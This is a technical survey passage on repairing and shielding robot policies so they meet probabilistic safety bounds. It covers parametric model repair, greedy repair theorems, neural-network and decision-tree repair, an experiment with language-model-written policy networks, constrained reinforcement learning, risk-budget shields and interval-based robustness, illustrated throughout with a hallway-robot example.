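*Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) defined the general problem. The designer decides which states of a Markov chain are controllable and adds adjustable amounts, called parameters, to the probabilities of the transitions that leave them. In each state the parameters must sum to zero, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. A program derives the risk as a function of the parameters, then searches for values that bring the risk within the bound while changing the model as little as possible. The change is typically measured as a weighted sum of the squared parameters, and the weights let the designer penalize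 some changes more than others.

To derive the function, the program removes states one at a time. When it removes a state s, it connects every predecessor i directly to every successor j:

new P(i, j) = P(i, j) + P(i, s) × P(s, j) / (1 − P(s, s)).

The division allows for any number of repeated visits to s before the run moves on. For the hallway, this gives the formula found by hand, (0.01 + 0.19q)/(1 + q), with q = 0.6 − v. The only parameter, v, is how much the robot lowers its probability of passing. The risk reaches the limit at q = 2/7, so the smallest repair is v = 0.314. This repair also gives the quickest compliant policy, because the robot started out too fast and the repair stops exactly at the limit. A robot that starts with q = 0.2 already complies, so repair doesn't change it, even though it is slower than it needs to be. Bartocci and colleagues also define a version that maximises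 the expected reward minus a penalty for the change, which could make a policy faster as well as safer.

The function is a fraction of two polynomials, which can have many terms. If the hallway robot has a separate probability of passing at each of its first n looks, the formula for the risk has up to 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, or about a million for 20 looks. The program also has to keep cancelling common factors, which is slow for large polynomials.

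Bartocci and colleagues tested the method on a model of an attack on the servers that translate web names into numerical addresses. Deriving the function took 0.39 seconds for a model with 10 states and almost nine hours for one with 14,992. The size of the model did not affect the optimisation that followed.

### Repairing the robot and not the people

A program that looks for the smallest repair will favour the numbers that need to change least. Suppose the designer also lets it alter the probability that PASS ends in contact, which is 0.1. Lowering this probability to 0.063 brings the total risk down to 0.05 with q still at 0.6. That is a change of 0.037, whereas repairing the robot's own behaviour takes a change of 0.314, so with equal weights the program would mostly change the number that describes the hallway. The repaired model would satisfy the formula, but the real robot would bump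 into people as often as before.

The parameters should therefore represent only what the designer controls. In the attack on the name servers, the server could choose its port numbers from a wider range, making the right one harder for an intruder to guess. It could not slow the intruder's guessing or make the requested names less popular, so Bartocci and colleagues kept those two values fixed. To hold the risk to 5%, the server needed 5 port numbers in the smallest model and 47 in the largest.

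Changing the 0.1 would be legitimate if the designer could change it in practice, for instance by building a narrower robot. The program's answer of 0.063 would then be a target, and the engineers would have to measure whether the new robot meets it.

The distinction matters more when the robot's policy is not yet fixed. *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, by Chen, Hahn and colleagues, changes an MDP's transition probabilities until the formula holds under every policy. In the hallway, one of those policies always passes, so the contact probability of PASS would have to fall to 0.05. The mathematics is also harder, because the worst policy can change as the parameters change, and a single fraction may no longer describe the risk. The best values may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down exactly, so the paper uses approximations. One method divides the possible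 values into regions and finds lower and upper bounds on the size of the smallest repair. The sampling methods are faster but give no lower bound, so the designer cannot tell how much smaller a repair might have been.

### Shifting probability in small steps

*A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* (Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that never derives the function.

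1. Compute the risk from every state with an ordinary model checker.
2. Stop if the risk from the initial state is within the bound.
3. Choose a state where the policy can change, and move some probability from riskier successors to safer ones.
4. Return to the first step, or give up if no state allows such a change.

For the hallway robot with q = 0.6, the model checker finds a risk of 0.01 in "clear" and 0.0775 in "occupied". In "occupied", passing has a risk of 0.1, while waiting once and then following the current policy has a risk of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0775, or about 0.044. The method therefore moves probability from PASS to WAIT. The table shows the repair in steps of 0.2.

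| Probability of passing | Risk after choosing PASS | Risk after choosing WAIT | Total contact risk | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.0775 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.0614 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 2.33 |

The third policy complies, so the repair ends there. It takes 2.33 steps on average, while the best compliant policy takes 2.11, because the last change lowered q by 0.2 and took it past the limit of 2/7. With changes of 0.05, the repair would end at q = 0.25 and an average of 2.2 steps, but would need seven changes instead of two, each followed by another check.

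Smaller steps would not always find the best policy. In the hallway, all policies with the same contact risk take the same average time, so it doesn't matter at which look the robot becomes more cautious. In a larger building, however, the robot might avoid the same amount of risk by waiting two steps at a doorway or two minutes at a lift. Pathak and colleagues' method chooses where to repair based on risk and then prefers small parameter changes, but it does not guarantee the lowest total cost. In their position paper on robust AI, they acknowledge that greedy repair can take rewards into account only heuristically and in a restricted way.

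The order of the repairs also affects how long they take. The program first looks for the most probable path from the initial state to the unsafe one, then gives priority to repairing states near the end of that path. If it began at the start, later repairs would change the risks that the earlier repairs were based on, and it might have to undo those earlier repairs.

### When is the greedy method guaranteed to work?

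Pathak and colleagues prove two theorems, the first of which is about soundness. Suppose that, wherever a repair changes the policy, it lowers the average risk of the next state, using the risks computed before the repair. Then no state's risk rises, and at least one state's risk falls. The old risks work like a certificate for the new chain, because the average old risk of the next state is never higher than the old risk of the current state. The program can therefore change the policy at several states using a single set of risks, without raising the risk of any state.

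In the small running example, an object moves at random between two places, and a robot moves between the same places trying to catch it. Catching it at place 2 is dangerous. Before the repair, the risk of this is 1/2 when the robot and the object start in different places. The repair raises the robot's probability of staying at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7 and does not change how the object moves. The risk falls to 1/3 if the robot starts at place 1, and to 4/9 if it starts at place 2, where its behaviour has not changed.

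The second theorem, on completeness, is that if the method can make no further repair, the risk from the initial state is as low as the permitted changes allow. To guarantee that the method reaches that point, every repair must shift probability by at least a fixed minimum, or else by as much as the parameters' ranges allow. Otherwise the repairs could shrink forever, for example by lowering q from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.45, then to 0.425, without ever getting below 0.4.

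Under both theorems, as in Bartocci and colleagues' definition, a repair cannot add or remove transitions. This can make a deterministic policy impossible to repair. The robot that always passes, for example, never goes from "occupied" to "clear", so making it wait occasionally would add a transition. The designer would first have to give WAIT a small probability. Repair also cannot turn a robot that sometimes passes into one that always waits, because that would remove a transition. If the bound were exactly 0.01, repair would fail even though always waiting would comply.

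The completeness theorem also requires that the designer be able to change the policy in each state separately, a condition its statement leaves out. Suppose a robot comes to two junctions that look the same to it, so it must turn left with the same probability at both, currently 0.7. At the first, left leads to a contact and right leads to the second junction. At the second, right leads to a contact and left to safety. The contact risk is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. Turning left half the time would lower it to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but would make the second junction more dangerous, so it does not count as a local repair. Turning left more often would make the first junction more dangerous. The method therefore stops at 0.79, although a better policy exists. The theorem holds for a robot that can choose its action probabilities separately in every state, such as the robot in the hallway.

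### A robot on a grid

Pathak and colleagues tested the method on policies that a simulated robot had learned by trial and error. The robot had to cross a square grid to reach a target without entering any "fatal" cells. The method could change the probabilities in each state independently, and it had to reduce the probability of entering a fatal cell to at most 0.001. The program stopped after 45 minutes if it had not finished.

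| States | Repairs before each check | Risk before | Risk after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 3.2 minutes |
| 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | timed out |
| 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 2.8 minutes |
| 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | timed out |
| 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 6.8 minutes |

The figures of 0.000 are rounded, so the risk may not be exactly zero. In the smallest of these models, the program changed 888 of about 521,000 transitions. The repairs took 0.003 seconds, and the program spent almost all its time checking the chain and choosing the next state to repair. Checking less often therefore saved a lot of time in the model with 262,145 states.

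In the largest model, checking less often was not enough to meet the risk target. Pathak and colleagues say that run finished in time, but the remaining risk was 0.036, 36 times the target. They also don't report how often the repaired robots still reached their destinations or how long they took.

The method also worked on two standard problems with shared parameters, despite the gap in the theorem. One was a protocol for anonymous communication. The test lowered one of the protocol's probabilities from its usual 0.8 to 0.1, and the program then had to bring the risk back to its original level. In a model with about 6.5 million states, the program raised the probability to 0.82. The shared parameter probably caused no trouble because raising it lowered the risk wherever it appeared, unlike the probability of turning left at the two junctions.

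### Learning, checking and repairing

Researchers in Italy made greedy repair the last stage of learn-verify-repair, the procedure described in the first section. In an early case study, *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, the humanoid robot iCub had to reach for objects near obstacles while keeping the probability of hitting the obstacles reasonably low.

Pathak and colleagues argued in 2014 that this procedure allows randomised policies, whereas learning methods designed for safety produce deterministic ones, which they considered less flexible or effective in practice. They also noted that the procedure works only under certain restrictions on the state space. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella explain the difficulty in the slides for a 2015 conference talk, *Verification-Enhanced Learning for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. Learning can handle very large or continuous state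 spaces, but verification needs a finite model of manageable size. A designer who divides the space into coarse cells to make the proof possible may leave the robot with too little detail to act well.

The talk accompanied the factory-to-home test, in which Pathak and colleagues moved from what they called relatively simple and confined cases to a robot working with a person. They wanted to know whether they could verify that the probability of a collision was negligible, and repair the robot's policy after its user's tuning had made it dangerous.

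The size of a repair matters to users because it determines how much of their adjustment survives. Suppose the hallway robot leaves the factory with q = 0.2. Its owner finds it slow and adjusts the rewards, and the robot learns to pass with probability 0.6. This policy fails the check, and greedy repair in steps of 0.2 brings q back to 0.2. The robot is safe again, but the owner has gained nothing. Repair by the smallest possible change would have stopped at q = 2/7 and saved the owner 0.22 steps per trip.

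A later journal paper, *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (Tacchella, 2017), presents the procedure as a general method for limiting the risk that a robot damages itself or its surroundings once learning is over. The paper classifies several ways to repair a policy, tests them on an artificially generated family of problems, and reports that its method was more effective than comparable ones. The difficulty of such problems is easy to vary, but tests on them cannot show how much of a real user's tuning a repair would preserve.

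### Networks and decision trees

A neural network is an extreme case of shared parameters, since changing one weight can alter the robot's action in thousands of states. A repair that prevents one contact may cause another elsewhere, so the guarantees of greedy repair do not apply to neural networks.

Several groups repair networks in other ways. Boetius and Leue (2024) repair a robot's learned policy using safety critics, which are learned estimates of how safe an action is. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) concerns robots in physical contact with people, such as powered prostheses. A person wearing one can't safely go through thousands of failed attempts while it learns, so the method uses supervised learning instead of trial and error, both to train a network to imitate recorded behaviour and to repair it. Learned estimates and predictions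 can be wrong, so a designer who needs a proof would still have to check the repaired network.

Decision trees are easier to repair. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, studies policies in which many trees each score every action, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. Their program runs the policy many times, finds runs that end badly, and identifies the decision at fault. A decision is at fault if some policy could still guarantee safety before it, but none can afterwards. For example, if a car stops correctly at 17 red lights and then decides to drive too fast, only the last decision needs repair.

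In any one state, each tree uses a single leaf, the end of one of its branches. The program can keep the trees' structure and make the smallest change to those leaves' scores that forces a different action. This also changes the scores in other states that use the same leaves, which often corrects similar faults. The new action may also be a fault, which a later round then has to find and fix. Repeating these steps eventually produces a policy that a final check can prove safe, provided that the model is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited.

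Cascioli and colleagues tested the procedure on 13 kinds of planning problem. With very few exceptions, the repaired policies were unsafe from fewer starting states and reached their goals at least as often as before. However, the final check often ran out of time, so many of the repaired policies have not been proved safe.

The procedure also ignores probabilities and considers only which outcomes are possible. In the hallway, even GO can end in contact, so safety is never certain in "occupied" or "clear". No decision there can change safety from certain to uncertain, so the program would find no faults in a robot that always squeezes past. Cascioli and colleagues suggest that with a permitted risk such as 0.05, a fault would be a decision that makes it impossible to stay within that limit. They leave methods for finding such faults to future work.

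### Repair by a language model

In November 2026, Gross tried a repair method with no theoretical guarantee. A language model reads a task description, the formula and the MDP in PRISM's language, then writes every weight of a small neural network directly as numbers. If the network's choices differ from a list of the best actions, the language model receives the differences and edits the weights. Storm then computes the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. If that probability is too low, the language model receives the result, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights again. The feedback doesn't identify which decisions caused the failure.

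Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write policy networks for three tasks: crossing slippery ice, driving a taxi that must refuel, and trading shares. Each model tried each task three times. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success at the first attempt. These runs show that language models can write good policies, but they do not test repair.

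A further experiment did. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel:

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2].

All six runs ended with a policy that satisfied this formula. In one, the first network already satisfied it with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the listed states. Editing the network to match the list raised that figure to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the formula fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker brought the probability back to 1.

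A designer who judged the repair by the share of correct actions would have approved the worse network. Many of the listed states never occur under the first policy, so its mistakes there do no harm. After the edit, few mistakes remained, but they must have included one that the taxi could not avoid.

Greedy repair guarantees that no state becomes riskier. An edit by a language model can turn a compliant policy into one that always fails, and nobody would notice without a fresh check after every edit. Gross's procedure guarantees only that Storm has checked the network it returns, and it may run out of rounds before it finds one that complies.

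The tasks were also tiny. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Even at this size, 48% of DeepSeek's answers and 29% of Kimi's had the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had a few rows too many or too few. Gross adds that the language models may have seen these public tasks during training. Only one of the 24 runs needed the model checker's feedback to repair a network, so the experiment shows such a repair is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

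## What if the robot must learn its policy?

The methods so far start from a table of transition probabilities. Designers turn to reinforcement learning mostly when they have no such table. A robot in a new hallway can try PASS and WAIT and learn which earns more reward, even if nobody knows how often either leads to contact. But a proof that the contact risk is at most 0.05 needs those probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

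The designer must also decide whether the side condition covers only the finished policy or every trip the robot makes while learning. The robot needs about 1,060 attempts to estimate the contact probability of PASS to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, by the same bound used for the wheelchair demonstrations. About 106 of those attempts would end in contact, which is harmless only in a simulator.

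Tests of the finished policy can miss rare failures. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 neural networks to steer a simulated robot past obstacles, and selected the five best. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verification program that considers every possible input found inputs that led each of them to act unsafely. A policy that collides on 0.6% of trips has a better than even chance of completing 100 trips without a collision.

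### Rewards derived from the formula

One family of methods turns an LTL formula into rewards, so that a standard learning algorithm can search for a policy that satisfies it. The designer first translates the formula into an automaton, as in model checking. The robot can update the automaton's state from the labels it observes as it moves, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities for this step.

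*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, by Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), uses a Rabin automaton, the kind introduced earlier for infinite tasks. The robot learns a separate policy for each of the automaton's pairs of state sets. It receives a penalty in states it may visit only finitely often, a positive reward in states it must visit infinitely often, and no reward elsewhere. They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the robot will find such a policy for one of the pairs, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

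However, the penalty can also be too large. Suppose a robot in the kitchen must charge again and again, and must eventually stay out of the hallway:

(G F charging) ∧ (F G ¬hallway).

The robot has to cross the hallway once to reach the charger. With a reward of 1 for each step at the charger and a discount factor of 0.99, the charging that follows the crossing is worth 99 when the robot enters the hallway. If the penalty for the hallway is more than 99, the best policy is to stay in the kitchen forever, which violates the formula. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of this kind can fail when the robot can remain forever in states that don't satisfy the formula, or when the automaton has several pairs. The theorem also doesn't apply to the original hallway, where no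 policy avoids contact with probability 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues use a different automaton, in which a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices. The automaton advances when the robot enters the first office and again when it enters the second, then returns to its accepting state.

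The robot receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Later rewards are multiplied by γ_B for each step in an accepting state and by γ for each other step. Both factors approach 1, but γ does so faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. If we ignore γ, a run that keeps returning to accepting states earns

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

while a run with only b such visits earns 1 − γ_Bᵇ. For ten visits, this is about 0.1 with γ_B = 0.99 and 0.01 with γ_B = 0.999. As the factors approach 1, the expected total therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the formula, which is what Bozkurt and colleagues prove.

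The result holds only in the limit. Suppose the hallway robot's goal is to maximise its probability of delivering the drink, which makes "delivered" the accepting state.

| Discount factor γ | Value of always PASS | Value of always WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.961 |
| limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

With γ = 0.9, the robot would learn to squeeze past everybody, because the method undervalues a late delivery. The ranking changes at γ ≈ 0.952, but the designer would need the unknown probabilities to calculate that threshold.

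The learning also needs unlimited experience to converge. Bozkurt and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. After trying PASS 20 times, a robot has a 12% chance of having seen no contact, in which case PASS would look harmless in its data. The limit theorem doesn't specify how many trips would make the estimates accurate enough. Even with exact estimates, the method would find the policy with the highest probability of success, not the fastest one that stays within 0.05.

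### A penalty that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning treats contact as a cost with its own limit. In a common version, the robot pays a penalty of λ steps for each contact, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier from the section on finding the best policy. The program adjusts λ after each batch of trips:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured contact rate − 0.05)).

The small number η sets how quickly the penalty changes. The penalty rises when there are too many contacts and falls when there are few.

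Suppose the hallway robot always learns the best policy for the current penalty λ. While λ is below 22.2, the robot always passes, so its contact rate is 0.1 and λ rises by 0.05η per batch. Above 22.2 it always waits, so its contact rate is 0.01 and λ falls by 0.04η per batch. In the long run λ hovers around 22.2 and the robot passes in 4/9 of the batches. Its contact rate averaged over training is then 0.05, which meets the limit, but in the batches where it passes the rate is twice the limit. Whether the final policy complies therefore depends on when training stops.

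A neural network that changes gradually may swing less sharply, but the measurements are also noisy. If a policy's true risk is 0.05, about one in eight batches of 100 trips will contain two contacts or fewer, and about one in eight will contain eight or more. The penalty will fall after the first kind of batch and rise after the second, even though the policy is exactly at the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as often effective in practice but unable to guarantee safety at any particular time.

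### Shields

A shield checks each action before the robot takes it, and blocks or replaces any that it classifies as too risky. The strictest shields block any action that could lead to a violation. In the hallway, such a shield would block both PASS and GO, and the robot would be stuck as soon as the hallway cleared.

Strict shields can work well where complete safety is possible. Corsi and colleagues tested one that prevented every collision while replacing only 5% to 11% of the actions. But checking every action made the system 31 to 40 times slower, so they used verification to find regions of the input space where the network is always safe, and switched the shield off there.

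*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) allows some risk. The method uses a model checker to compute the risk of each action, assuming that the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In the hallway, the risk is 0.1 for PASS and 0.01 for WAIT. A fixed limit of 0.05 would block PASS, although the robot could stay within that limit overall by passing on only some trips. A limit of 0.005 would block both actions. The same deadlock can occur if a child happens to run in front of the robot, because every action may then exceed the limit just when the robot has to act.

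To avoid deadlocks, Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield blocks an action if

δ × (risk of the action) > risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The safest action always remains available. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks PASS, because 0.05 is greater than 0.01. With δ = 0.1, it allows PASS, and the robot may then pass every time, at twice the permitted risk. No value of δ leads to the best compliant policy, which passes with probability 2/7.

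Limits on single actions don't bound the total risk either. If a robot goes through three doorways on a trip and takes an action with a risk of 0.04 at each one, its total risk is 1 − 0.96³, or about 0.115.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield used a model of the ghosts' behavior, learned from observation, and looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% in a larger maze with three. With four ghosts the player never won, because the ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround it, which was further ahead than the shield looked. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift robot at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

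### A risk budget for the whole trip

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a bound on the total risk by giving the robot a budget. Each state of the enlarged model includes the risk that the robot may still run. When the robot chooses how likely it is to take each action, it also sets a budget for each state that may come next, subject to two conditions:

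- the average of the next budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget;
- no budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

The budgets work like the promises of Ohlmann and colleagues, but they measure risk instead of safety. The smallest achievable risks come from the upper values of interval iteration.

In the hallway, the robot starts with a budget of 0.05. "Contact" needs a budget of 1, "clear" needs 0.01 and "delivered" needs 0. The robot can choose the budget for the case where it waits and the person is still there.

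| Budget if the person is still there | Highest permitted probability of passing now |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2/7 |
| 0.01 | 4/9 |
| 0.09 | 0 |

These rows correspond to the three fastest compliant policies found earlier. With a risk budget of 0.01, a robot that doesn't pass at once has to wait until the hallway clears. With a budget of 0.09, the robot waits first and keeps most of its risk budget for after a second look.

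Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that every policy learned within the shield keeps to the bound, both during training and afterwards. They also prove that the best of these policies is as good as the best compliant policy if the smallest risks are exact. The bound during training is still 5%, so 1,000 training trips could include about 50 contacts. The designer must leave the shield in place after training, because the proof covers the robot and the shield together.

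Building the shield requires knowing every probability that affects safety, which leaves nothing to learn in the hallway example. In Pac-Man, the learner can still work out the best way to collect the coins, since this has no effect on whether a ghost catches the player.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with permitted risks between 0.001 and 0.05 and up to 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded learner stayed safe throughout training and earned full or nearly full reward in all four grid tasks that involved bombs or lava. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded learner when the shortest route crossed lava. Two constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also seemed to learn the safety limits, but they earned less reward than the shielded learner in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these methods may converge slowly when the limit is strict.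 The comparison favours the shield because it had the safety probabilities from the start, while the other methods had to learn from violations.

### Can a shield allow every safe policy?

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield that only observes the robot's actions cannot both guarantee a probabilistic bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot enters hallway A or hallway B with equal probability. In either hallway, rushing always ends in contact and moving carefully never does. If the probability of contact may be at most 0.5, the robot may rush in A or in B, but not in both. When the robot starts to rush in A, the shield would need information about what the robot would have done in B, which it never reaches on that trip. The budget shield avoids this problem by requiring the robot to divide its permitted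 risk between A and B in advance.

Heck and colleagues also build shields that at first allow only the safest actions. They then add riskier choices from the robot's past behaviour one at a time, as long as the worst policy that the shield would allow stays within the limit. The robot can use an unfinished shield, provided that the shield changes only between trips. The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone that ignores safety, with a permitted crash probability of 0.2.

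| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 1 |
| safest actions only | 0 | 0.207 |
| fixed margin above the safest action | 0.240, fails | 1 |
| built from earlier trips | 0.200 | 0.656 |
| built during use | 0.160 | 0.538 |
| built from earlier trips, without memory | 0.054 | 0.239 |

The margin shield, a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues, didn't block anything, so the drone broke the limit. Memory made a large difference because a shield that stores earlier choices can account for the risk the drone has already taken. All these shields need the exact probabilities.

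### Guarantees from samples

If nobody knows the probabilities, the designer can still get a guarantee with a stated confidence. The simplest way is to stop the learning and count contacts in a trial of the finished policy, as in the example with animals. For a limit of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 59 independent trips without contact are enough, or 93 trips if the designer plans to allow one contact. The limit of 0.000014 per trip would require about 214,000 trips without contact. If the robot resumes learning, the trial has to start again.

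In their 2026 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the budget shield so that one set of samples covers every policy the robot might learn. They try each action N times in each state and count the outcomes. For each outcome, they use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for proportions, to find an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. If each of the ψ intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, all of them are right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. The shield then applies the budget conditions using the worst probabilities inside the intervals. The side condition therefore holds in every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals, including the true model if the intervals are right.

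The next table applies this to the hallway with an overall confidence of 95%, assuming the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The robot keeps its budget at 0.05 while the person stays.

| Tries of each action | Highest possible risk of always waiting | Highest permitted probability of passing | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.059 | no shield possible | – |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
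| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| exact probabilities | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2.1 |

With 100 tries, the intervals are so wide that even the robot that always waits might exceed the limit. More data narrows the intervals, so the shield lets the robot pass more often and trips get shorter.

The robot would have to collect these samples before it had a shield. It would make contact about 110 times with 1,000 tries of each action, and about 1,100 times with 10,000 tries. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the samples come from a simulator or from earlier data. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulated hallway. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about robots that learn only from recorded data.

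Samples also cannot rule out an outcome that has never occurred. If nobody opened a door into the hallway during data collection, the intervals alone don't show that nobody ever will. The designer has to either state which outcomes are possible or assume that any possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it.

The 2026 experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields met that level whenever they could be constructed, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as samples increased. In one version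 of Pac-Man, small samples were not enough to construct any interval shield. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test games in each of three training runs, which is too few to confirm a risk of 1%. The main evidence that these shields are safe is therefore the proof.

The amount of data needed grows with the size of the model. For a grid of 81 cells with four actions in each, 20,000 samples per action add up to about 6.5 million samples. The amount needed to test a single finished policy doesn't depend on the number of states, but such a test offers no protection while the robot learns.

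### Choosing a method

| Method | What the designer needs in advance | Guarantee for the finished policy | Guarantee while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards from an automaton | formula and labels | highest probability of success, in the limit | none |
| adjustable penalty | a cost and its limit | approximate compliance, without proof | none |
| shield relative to the safest action | safety probabilities | no bound on total risk | no bound on total risk |
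| budget shield | safety probabilities | the bound holds | the bound holds on every trip |
| budget shield with intervals | samples of every action | the bound holds, with stated confidence | the same, once sampling is over |
| trial of the finished policy | nothing about the model | the bound holds, with stated confidence | none |

A designer with a good simulator can let the robot make its mistakes there and choose mainly by the third column. A robot that has to learn among people needs a budget shield, and someone has to obtain the probabilities or samples the shield needs without putting those people at risk.

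Some researchers try to avoid this requirement by learning the shield's risk estimates as well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that the robot will complete a whole multi-step manoeuvre safely. In a simulated city, the robot trained considerably more safely with this shield than with one that judged single steps, and it performed its tasks equally well. *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of how safely the robot could still behave. Its formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be poorest early in training. The theory also focuses on deterministic environments.

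## What is the proof worth when the model is wrong?

A proof that the hallway robot makes contact on at most 5% of trips is a theorem about a three-row table. If people in a real hallway behave differently from those in the table, the theorem is still true but doesn't describe that hallway. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, regard this as an inherent problem for most formal verification, and a harder one for autonomous robots in changing surroundings than for conventional systems.

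Human behavior can also make the model wrong. Someone who steps aside for a new robot may stop doing so after a month. People also react to the robot, so if the designer measured the 0.5 chance of leaving with a robot that always waited, it may not hold for one that sometimes squeezes past. The probability may also be an average that describes no individual. If half of the people leave at the first step and the other half never leave, the frequency after one step is 0.5, as in the model, but the robot that waits up to twice and then passes would have a contact risk of 0.055 instead of 0.0325.

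Optimisation leaves no margin for such errors. The quickest compliant policy, which passes with probability 2/7, uses all of the permitted risk of 0.05, so any unfavourable error takes it over the limit. The table gives the true contact risk of three policies when one assumption is wrong.

| What the robot does in "occupied" | Model correct | PASS causes contact with probability 0.15, not 0.1 | Person leaves with probability 0.2 per step, not 0.5 | Robot fails to notice the person at 20% of looks, and passes |
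|---|---|---|---|---|
| always WAIT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 0.0325 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.0496 |
| PASS with probability 2/7, otherwise WAIT | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.07 | 0.064 |

In the last column, a robot whose policy is always to wait behaves like one that passes with probability 0.2. The figure of 0.04 assumes that each look is independent of the others. If the camera misses one person in five for the whole trip, perhaps because of dark clothing, the average risk is 0.028, but each person it misses faces a risk of 0.1. The figure also assumes that the robot is as careful when passing people it hasn't detected as when passing people it has. If contact is five times as likely with people it hasn't detected, the risk of always waiting is 0.17.

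Testing is partly open to the same objection, because a trial in one home is weak evidence about another. But a trial does include real people's reactions, which the proof leaves out. With a model, though, the designer can calculate which wrong assumption would do the most damage and choose a policy that tolerates it.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. A robust policy must satisfy the side condition for every set of probabilities within those bounds. Suppose the designer knows only that PASS causes contact with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. At the upper end, a robot that passes with probability q has a contact risk of

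(0.01 + 0.29q)/(1 + q),

which reaches 0.05 at q = 1/6. The average trip then takes 17/7 steps, or about 2.43, compared with 2.11 when the designer knows that the probability is 0.1. The extra 0.32 steps are the price of the wider guarantee.

If the true probability is 0.15, the robot can squeeze past on at most 2/7 of its trips, so no policy of any kind can do better. The argument is the same as for the original optimum.

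If the true probability is 0.1, the robust robot's risk is only 0.036, and it is slower than it needs to be. More data could make it faster. The bound used for the wheelchair demonstrations gives a range of 0.05 to 0.15 after about 1,060 tries of PASS, if a tenth of them end in contact. About 6,600 tries would narrow the range to between 0.08 and 0.12 and shorten the average trip by 0.16 steps, to 2.27. About 660 of those tries would end in contact, so this much testing makes sense only in a simulator or with padded dummies.

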